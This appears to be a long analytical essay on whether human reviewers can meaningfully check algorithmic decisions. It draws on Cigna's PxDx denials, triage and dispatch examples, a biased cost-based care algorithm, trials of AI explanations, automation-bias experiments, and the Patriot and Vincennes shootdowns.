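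Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple way to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, using software that was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. PxDx covers about 50 services, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, in the trade publication Becker's. Cigna also points out that the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but still denied that it was an "algorithm". The time limit applies either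 way, because even a simple list of codes can generate denials faster than doctors can read the files.

A review time of 1.2 seconds doesn't show how many denials were wrong. A mismatch may reflect a clerical error or a test that the patient didn't need. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), about 80 per cent of the denials that customers appealed were overturned. But Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If both figures held for PxDx, appeals would have reversed about 4 in every 100 denials. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80 per cent can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed.

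Cigna denied coverage for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the medical record reversed it seven months after the test, a delay that was tolerable only because Cigna could still pay the bill. Extra seconds would not have helped the first doctor much if, as the former employees said, the directors saw no records.

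Two Cigna members sued in California in July 2023, and the state's insurance department was working with other regulators to investigate. On 31 March 2025 a federal court let the class action proceed, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025), but the court dismissed all claims by three of the six plaintiffs and every plaintiff's claim for the unpaid benefits. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and an earlier order had set the California trial for 30 November 2027. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The court has not yet decided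 whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful.

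## Information: what the reviewer and the system each know

Having time to review a recommendation helps little if the reviewer has nothing to check it against. Suppose software ranks the patients waiting in an emergency department, and a triage nurse can overrule the ranking. How much the nurse's veto adds depends on which of them has the facts that should determine the order.

The software may use more readings than the nurse can weigh in time. Suppose it ranks a woman with an infection above a man in obvious pain. Over her last six readings, her breathing has quickened slightly and her blood pressure has drifted down, but no single reading is alarming. The nurse has two minutes, looks only at the latest reading, and sees a woman who seems well. If the nurse then moves the man up, that decision leaves out five of the six readings. A veto adds little in this case, and the nurse would do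 better with more time or with a screen that plots the readings as a line.

The nurse may instead have a fact that nobody gave the software. For example, a man comes in with stomach pain, and the form records his temperature, his pulse and a pain score of four out of ten. The software ranks him near the bottom. The nurse can see that he is grey, sweating and unable to stand up straight, but the form has no box for any of this. Dispatchers are often in the same position, because they may know something about a location or scene that isn't in the software's data. A veto adds most in such cases because it is based on evidence that the ranking left out.

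The reviewer and the system may also rely on the same wrong record. Suppose a woman of 70 has hit her head in a fall. If she takes a blood thinner, bleeding inside the skull is more likely and she should be seen sooner. She does take one, but another clinic prescribed it last week and it isn't on her medication list. The software ranks her low based on that list, and the nurse reads the same list and agrees. The nurse's agreement looks like a second opinion but adds no evidence, because both judgments rely on the same list. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, appears to have been an error of this kind.

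The break-even formula shows why. A nurse who can see signs that the software lacks may catch many errors with few false overrides. A nurse who has only the record that misled the software can't, because nothing in it separates wrong recommendations from right ones. The nurse then overrides both at the same rate, so c equals f. If the nurse always picks the right replacement for a wrong recommendation, the formula reduces to

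change in accuracy = −f·(1 − 2e)

which is negative whenever the software is right more than half the time. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, overriding 5 per cent on a hunch would correct 5 errors and create 45. The best the nurse can do with that record is to accept everything, and then the veto adds nothing.

The nurse can avoid this by asking the woman what tablets she takes. If medication lists are wrong in 2 per cent of cases, patients' own accounts are wrong in 5 per cent, and the errors are unrelated, both sources are wrong in only 1 case in 1,000. But not every reviewer has a second source. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* points out that clinicians in rich settings can compare an AI's output with further tests or a specialist's opinion, while those in poorer countries often lack the data to confirm a diagnosis. It concludes that explanations are critical there,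 but an explanation based on the wrong medication list would only repeat the mistake.

A shared source can also limit a reviewer when it is merely incomplete. Software tested in Copenhagen analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, using only the audio that dispatchers also heard. Dispatchers and software missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer, according to Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

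### Errors that no single case reveals

A fully accurate record can still mislead if the software uses it to predict the wrong thing. One example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

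The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that the patients who needed the most care would cost the most. Its cost predictions were about equally good for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues say the likely reasons include barriers such as transport and childcare, and discrimination and mistrust within health care. The score therefore understated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted their costs correctly.

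The hospital's programme automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those selected. To estimate their share without the bias, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5 per cent.

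Doctors had a chance to correct the error. The programme referred everyone above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received information from the patient's records and could consider enrolling them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. A random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone, but they show little sign that human review corrected the error effectively.

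A doctor would miss the problem because it is a difference between two averages, which can't be seen in a single patient. A Black patient with five chronic conditions and a score at the 97th percentile looks unremarkable, because plenty of White patients with that score also have five conditions. Even a doctor who kept count would struggle to find the error. On a hypothetical list of 1,500 patients, 45 would be in the top 3 per cent, and at the hospital's rate about 8 of them would be Black. If the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5, the margin of error on the difference in averages between those 8 and the other 37 is about two conditions either way, twice the gap the doctor would be looking for.

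A low score is even harder to question. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect past undertreatment instead of good health. The paper cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one centre, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed what the algorithm predicted from cost to a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

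The remedy therefore came from people who compared thousands of patients and changed what the algorithm predicted. Later work suggests that such checks need not be large. AEquity, a method described in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, identified the least biased prediction target from a sample of 1,024 patients. Such checks are not yet routine, and *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported in 2024 that there was no agreed quantitative method for assessing deployed models. *From Algorithm to Bedside* makes a simpler suggestion, that clinicians ask what a tool predicts and how its makers defined it. Doctors who knew that the score predicted spending would at least have had a reason to distrust a low score.

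### Whether explanations restore control

A common proposal is for software to explain each recommendation. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. An explanation passes information from the software to the reviewer, so it should help most when the software has data that the reviewer had no time to weigh, such as the woman's six readings. It can't supply what the nurse saw in the waiting room, although it may show that the software didn't include that observation. For the cost-based algorithm, an explanation of one patient's score would have listed accurate insurance claims that did predict higher spending.

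Jabbour and colleagues tested the proposal in a randomised trial published in 2023. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with an image-based explanation. Systematically biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them.

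The University of Michigan reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features that the biased models were using, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations made a 2.3-point difference, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial can't rule out a useful benefit. But even at the top of that range, clinicians with a biased model and explanations would have been about four points less accurate than with no AI.

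*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy to argue that systems should rely more on verification than on explanation. That may be right, but accuracy fell further without explanations. The trial therefore shows that explanations failed to prevent the fall, but gives no evidence that they caused it.

More recent experiments mostly find that explanations change how much people rely on advice without helping them to tell good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice (the catch rate) 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. Explanations improved appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, because participants followed correct advice more often, which lowered the false override rate. But the study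 found no sign that explanations pushed participants less strongly towards following advice when it was wrong.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose significantly when they saw the explanation.

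One possible reason is that people read the explanation instead of checking the case. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing an AI's advice on staff rotas. When explanations were shown, people looked more at them and less at the rota, but accepted about as much of the advice as without them.

Wagner and Schlippe surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), and 88 per cent agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the explanation methods tested. The explanations may not have caused this, since clinicians in the Jabbour trial also followed biased models that gave no explanation.

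Other results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one in which explanations improved clinicians' combined score for accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But a combined score can rise just because people accept more of the correct ones. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* provides stronger evidence. In some tasks where both the unaided person and the AI were wrong, seeing the explanation for the AI's wrong prediction led people to the right answer. An explanation may sometimes give people enough information to reason for themselves.

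The reviewer's experience also matters, though studies seem to disagree about how. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and had no significant benefit for experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made laypeople more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Both results make sense if less experienced people follow explained advice more readily, whether or not it is correct.

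*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends combining explanations of how a model works in general with measures of how it treats different groups. This could have exposed the cost-based algorithm's unfairness, but only if the auditors had compared patients' illnesses, because the algorithm looked fair when judged by cost.

### What the system asks of the person

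Designers can also change what the software asks the reviewer to contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares such arrangements using the oracle machine, a concept from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. In the paper, the oracle is a person, who may answer wrongly.

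They call a question a "real query" if the program can take different paths depending on the answer and those paths do not all have the same possible outputs. A button that only stops the program doesn't count. Arrangements then differ in how many real queries they contain:

| Arrangement | Real queries | Example in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The software proposes one order, and the nurse can only let it stand or stop it |
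| Endpoint action | One, at the end | The software shows five possible orders, and the nurse picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | The software asks whether the man can stand, reranks the patients, asks what tablets the woman takes, and so on |

In mathematical terms, a monitored program computes a function that doesn't depend on the person, who can only stop the program early. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, which turns the whole problem into one question whose answer is the final output. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, which can use any number of answers during the computation.

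A veto may belong to either of the first two rows. In the case of one ambulance and two patients, the dispatcher's veto is an endpoint action if rejecting the man sends the crew to the woman, because the dispatcher's answer then determines the output. If rejecting him stops the dispatch without sending the crew to her, the dispatcher is only monitoring.

The arrangement also affects whether a reviewer's knowledge reaches the ranking. A monitoring nurse who sees the grey, sweating man can stop the list but can't move him up it. A nurse who picks from five orders can choose one that places him higher, if there is one. If the nurse answers repeated questions, the software can use what the nurse saw to rerank everybody. Those questions won't correct the woman's medication list if the nurse answers them from that list, but a prompt to ask the woman directly would.

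Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it lets a given person help solve the widest range of problems. This claim is about what is possible in principle, and people have limits that oracles don't. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish over a million outcomes, and answering them is far more practical than choosing from a list of a million options. But at ten seconds each, the questions take more than three minutes, and the nurse has only two. Chiodo and colleagues also warn that long exchanges tire people and that many small answers may barely change the result.

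Repeated exchange also means the reviewer's mistakes can affect the software's advice. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, report influence in both directions. If a nurse's wrong first impression shapes the software's advice, the nurse may mistake that advice for independent confirmation.

A person monitoring a system may learn too late what the software has detected. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a pedestrian. The software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but misclassified her for most of that time, and it warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds, so inattention also contributed. According to Chiodo and colleagues, criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, an Uber employee.

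They use such cases to argue that explaining a decision unavoidably trades off against assigning legal responsibility for it. A repeated exchange leaves a series of questions and answers that shows what went into the result. But if the ranking is wrong after a dozen answers, it is hard to tell which answer, or which calculation between two answers, caused the error. When a person makes only one decision at the end, their contribution is clear, but the process that produced the options remains opaque.

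The formal definitions don't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. The argument depends on how hard it is to trace causes through a long exchange, and good records could make tracing them easier. A hospital that saved every answer and the exact version of the software could rerun the case with one answer changed and see whether the ranking changed. This would not settle every case, since two wrong answers might each have been enough to cause the error, or a different answer might have led to different questions.

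A clear record of who decided does not ensure that the right person takes the blame. The Uber driver was easy to identify, but the company had built a system that gave 0.2 seconds' warning. A nurse who picks one of five unexplained rankings is also easy to identify, but may have had no way of knowing that the ranking was wrong.

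## Automation bias and distrust of algorithms

A triage nurse with the time and the facts to reject a wrong ranking may accept it anyway, and on another shift may reject a ranking that was right. The first error is automation bias and the second is algorithm aversion. Together with the two ways of getting it right, they make up the four possible outcomes of a review:

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
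|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

A single error of either kind doesn't prove a bias. If the software is right 98 times in 100, a nurse who always follows it will make two errors, but may still be trusting it about as much as it deserves. An error suggests bias more strongly if the nurse had easy access to evidence against the ranking and didn't look at it.

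### How automation bias arises

Without software, a triage nurse has to gather evidence before ranking patients, for example by taking a pulse, asking what tablets a patient takes or watching a patient try to stand. When software supplies the ranking, the nurse only has to decide whether anything looks wrong with it, and can do that at a glance. The nurse then uses the ranking as a shortcut and never collects the facts that would have contradicted it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described this in 1996 as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing".

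Attention also falls when a system is usually right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who wrote after testing the company's Autopilot that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. Similarly, a nurse who checks rankings from software with a 2 per cent error rate will find one error in every 50 on average, and the other 49 checks will seem like wasted effort.

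More reliable automation can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A more accurate system can be safer even when people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one triage system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and nurses catch 60 per cent of its errors, while another is wrong in 2 per cent of cases and nurses catch only 20 per cent of its errors. If the nurses never overrule a correct ranking, the first system leaves 4 uncorrected errors per 100 cases and the second leaves 1.6. Patients are safer with the second system, although the nurses' veto corrects only 0.4 errors per 100 cases, compared with 6 under the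 first.

Another cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust it too little. If the software puts the woman twelfth in the queue, a nurse who thinks this is too low may move her only to eighth, though the same nurse would have put her second without seeing the ranking. Even the pathologists who had judged the same images weeks earlier moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate. A nurse who ranks the patients before seeing the software's list is anchored to their own answer instead.

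Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, which researchers call an error of commission, or to fail to act because the system raised no alert, which they call an error of omission. A veto gives little protection against omissions. If software meant to flag patients who are getting worse does not flag a man who is grey and sweating, the nurse has no recommendation to reject.

Later researchers often trace the idea to a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Participants monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and some without. Those with the aid made both kinds of error. They missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without it did. They also followed its wrong directives even when their training and other, fully accurate instruments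 contradicted them.

### Why people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion often starts with a visible mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms forecast more accurately than humans. This reaction is understandable but usually too strong. A nurse using software that is right 98 per cent of the time should expect, on average, one error in the first 50 rankings, so one such error is no reason to think the software worse than advertised. Research suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which would make aversion a particular problem in emergency care and war.

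The same person can show both automation bias and distrust of algorithms. A nurse whose overall compliance rate looks reasonable might still follow the software on children with fevers, where it is weak, and overrule it on chest pain, where it is strong.

Aversion is also harder to recognise than automation bias. A nurse who rejects a correct ranking may distrust the software, or may have no opinion about it and feel sure of their own first answer. Showing the nurse how accurate the software is might help in the first case, and showing them how accurate their own decisions are might help in the second.

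### The aircraft identification experiment

Most experiments on automation bias have used small American samples, and few have involved military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania. The samples were representative, except that those in Russia and China covered only urban adults.

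Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each participant judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The first five pictures showed enough to work out the answer. The last five were harder, and one of the three features could be completely hidden.

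After participants gave a first answer, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, offered a recommendation, and they could keep their answer or change it. The instructions described the team member either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing and training. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. These three variations gave eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood.

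Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with a recommendation, and did so more often when the adviser was well tested. When advisers were well tested, participants followed the human most often, but when advisers were still in testing, they preferred the AI. People who had done well in practice changed their answers less often. After AI advice, those with no correct practice answers changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

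Horowitz and Kahn's main finding was that people with middling knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answers after AI advice. They combined each person's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it into an index from 0 to 1. Holding other characteristics at their averages, they estimated that people with the lowest score switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with a peak of 25 per cent at middling scores and 16 per cent at the top. They explain the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this account, complete novices are wary of AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

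The evidence for the last part of that account is thin. The published coefficients give the 16 per cent figure at an index score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.86. At that score the same equation gives about 19 or 20 per cent, roughly where the curve started. Few people scored near the top, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

The curve also measures how often people switched, not how often they were wrong. In half of the conditions the advice was correct, so switching to follow it corrected a mistake. Horowitz and Kahn report that, among people who had done poorly when practising, the share of AI-prompted switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. This finding is more useful than the curve for choosing reviewers, because it suggests that knowledge of AI may help people decide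 which advice to follow.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds in which the advice came from an AI, because participants could check that advice against the picture.

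| | Comparable public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The rates in the second row look low because they include the rounds in which the advice was right. The third row excludes those rounds, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets.

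Even the third row probably understates how persuasive the wrong advice was. It appears to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, so the advice only confirmed it. With two possible answers, the public's 52 per cent accuracy during practice was barely better than guessing. If both groups did as well in the easy rounds as during practice, wrong advice led the public to abandon a correct answer about 35 per cent of the time, and the cadets about 11 per cent.

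Kahn and colleagues' figures for algorithm aversion probably don't show that people rejected correct advice nearly half the time. They say they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would give 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice. The reported total is 1,592, so it seems to include all of these rounds, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant.

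About 800 of those rounds would have carried correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 cases of aversion. That would mean the public rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations, which is implausible. In most of the 718 cases, participants had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The near-identical rates therefore don't show that cadets and civilians distrust algorithms equally, or that aversion is more common than automation bias, as the paper concludes. Kahn and colleagues do caution that people may have kept an answer because they were confident in it.

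The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Comparable members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. The paper's summary tables put overall switching at about twice these levels, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the percentages. The full sample of 9,000 did respond to the description, so indifference to it may be limited to young, educated civilians.

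Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. In this experiment, though, the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other. Trusting software more because it is said to be well tested would help the cadets if the claim were honest, but could mislead them if a supplier exaggerated its testing.

It isn't clear what made the cadets better at resisting wrong advice. They scored higher on the AI index, but the index had no detectable effect on errors once the model controlled for group membership. Military training or the type of student West Point admits might explain the gap. The cadets were all American and 28 per cent were women, while the civilians came from nine countries and 57 per cent were women. The model adjusted for sex but not for country.

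It also doesn't adjust for the date, although the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology, which is true, but people's willingness to believe an AI may well have changed in three years. The cadets were also students who volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and misjudging a picture put nobody's life at risk.

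Both experiments also differ from a working allocation system in ways that probably reduce automation bias. Participants answered before they saw the advice, and the screen reminded them of their answer when they made the final choice, so they anchored on their own judgement. The advice was wrong about half the time and each person saw it at most ten times, so nobody could grow complacent with a system that was usually right. The experiments couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

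### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

Military accidents often serve as examples of trusting automation too much or too little. In 2003, US Army crews trusted a missile defence system that mistook friendly aircraft for missiles. In 1988, a US Navy crew shot down an airliner although their ship's data showed that it was climbing, not diving to attack. The official inquiries only partly support this contrast.

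On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air defence crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

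This supports the charge of automation bias, but the battery's crew had little evidence against the classification. Under the system known as identification friend or foe, a friendly aircraft should answer an automatic radio query with a coded signal, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its own crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode, and its crew had no wider picture of the airspace because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The software's criteria covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. A US investigation (2004) found that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*.

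In April 2003 Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If they were all relying on similar data, their agreement was little extra evidence that the identification was right.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for conditions in Iraq. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong.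 A crew expecting a mass missile attack could reasonably trust the same software far more.

The inquiries therefore suggest that much of the excessive trust came from the Army's procedures. An operator who follows orders to trust a system may have no personal bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita make a similar argument about organisations. They note that the Army and the Navy had air defence systems with very similar automatic functions, but the Army favoured the system's decisions while the Navy favoured its sailors' decisions.

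The Navy's approach had failed 15 years earlier, on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and her co-authors say in both papers that the ship's combat system, Aegis, correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected or failed to recognise this.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contradicts that account. In his endorsement of the inquiry, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, which was left to human judgement. The crew therefore had no correct identification from Aegis to reject, but they did misread accurate sensor data.

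Their first mistake was to identify the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, which Iran used for both civilian and military flights. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, an operator picked up a military identification signal from an aircraft on the ground there and matched it to the airliner. Aegis also detected the airliner's civilian signal, but the officer coordinating air defence knew that Iranian military aircraft could transmit both. He had a sailor check the published flight schedule. The sailor found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and its destination was in another time zone.

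The crew then misread the airliner's altitude. It was climbing, and had passed 13,000 feet when the ship fired, but a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. Three others shared that belief, perhaps not independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* adds that the crew thought the slow-moving airliner was flying at a fighter's speed.

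Anchoring would explain this sequence, since a crew that already believed it was tracking an F-14 would expect it to dive. But the investigators couldn't satisfactorily reconcile the reports with the recorded data. The chairman doubted that the altitude error had decided the outcome. The captain had less than five minutes, was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and had received no answer to his warnings to the aircraft. The chairman was defending his own forces and placed the main blame on Iran, so his judgement should be treated with some caution. Still, he recommended that the Navy look into showing on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which suggests that the way the data was presented to the crew was part of their difficulty.

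The Vincennes is thus a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew had no algorithmic advice to reject. The emergency dispatchers who ignored correct software alerts about cardiac arrest are a better example. The Vincennes case still shows that human control can fail even when a machine's data are accurate, and that giving people a larger share of the decision does not automatically make it safer.

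### When reducing one error increases the other

After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended more oversight and control by operators. The crew of the Vincennes had a great deal of both and still shot down an airliner. The advice may have been right for Iraq, but how much it helps depends on how well operators can tell false alarms from real threats.

In the Patriot example, nine of the 13 alarms are real and four are false. If every shot hits, a crew that always fires stops all nine missiles but also shoots down four friendly aircraft. Suppose the Army then trains the crew to be suspicious of the software, and the crew rejects three of the four false alarms but hesitates too long over two of the missiles. Automation bias has fallen sharply, and three more aircraft return safely. But two missiles get through, so whether the training has saved lives depends on where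 they land.

Policymakers focus more on the wrong advice people follow than on the correct advice they reject. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* by October 2024. It urges states to train personnel to make informed judgements about AI systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. If training helps people recognise wrong advice, both errors may fall, but if it only makes them warier, they will also reject more correct advice. An army or hospital that records only the wrong recommendations its staff followed would see the same improvement in either case, so it also has to count the correct recommendations they rejected.

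## Authority: who may override, what it costs them and what the law requires

Counting the recommendations that staff reject helps an organisation judge how they use their veto, but it can also deter them from using it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that under the handbook for Poland's job-centre software, the system recorded every change a clerk made. A clerk who left a wrong profile alone therefore made no change for anyone to check. During the pilot, a trainer who had helped to design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

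### The price of disagreeing

A simple model shows how strongly such arrangements can favour agreement. Suppose a dispatcher thinks there is a chance p that the software has put the wrong patient first. Let a be the personal cost to the dispatcher of overriding a correct recommendation, in blame or discipline, and b the cost of following a wrong one. Both figures allow for the chance that nobody notices the mistake. Let r be the trouble of writing down a reason, which the service demands only for overrides. Overriding then costs the dispatcher r + (1 − p)·a on average, and following costs p·b. Dispatchers who thought only of their own position would override when

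p > (a + r) / (a + b)

With one ambulance and two patients, and if both possible errors are equally harmful, the patients do best when the dispatcher overrides at any p above 50 per cent. The table gives the dispatcher's own threshold for some invented costs:

| Situation | a | b | r | Overrides if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no written reason | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, written reason for overrides | 10 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
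| The same, but four in five wrong acceptances go unnoticed | 10 | 2 | 1 | 92% |
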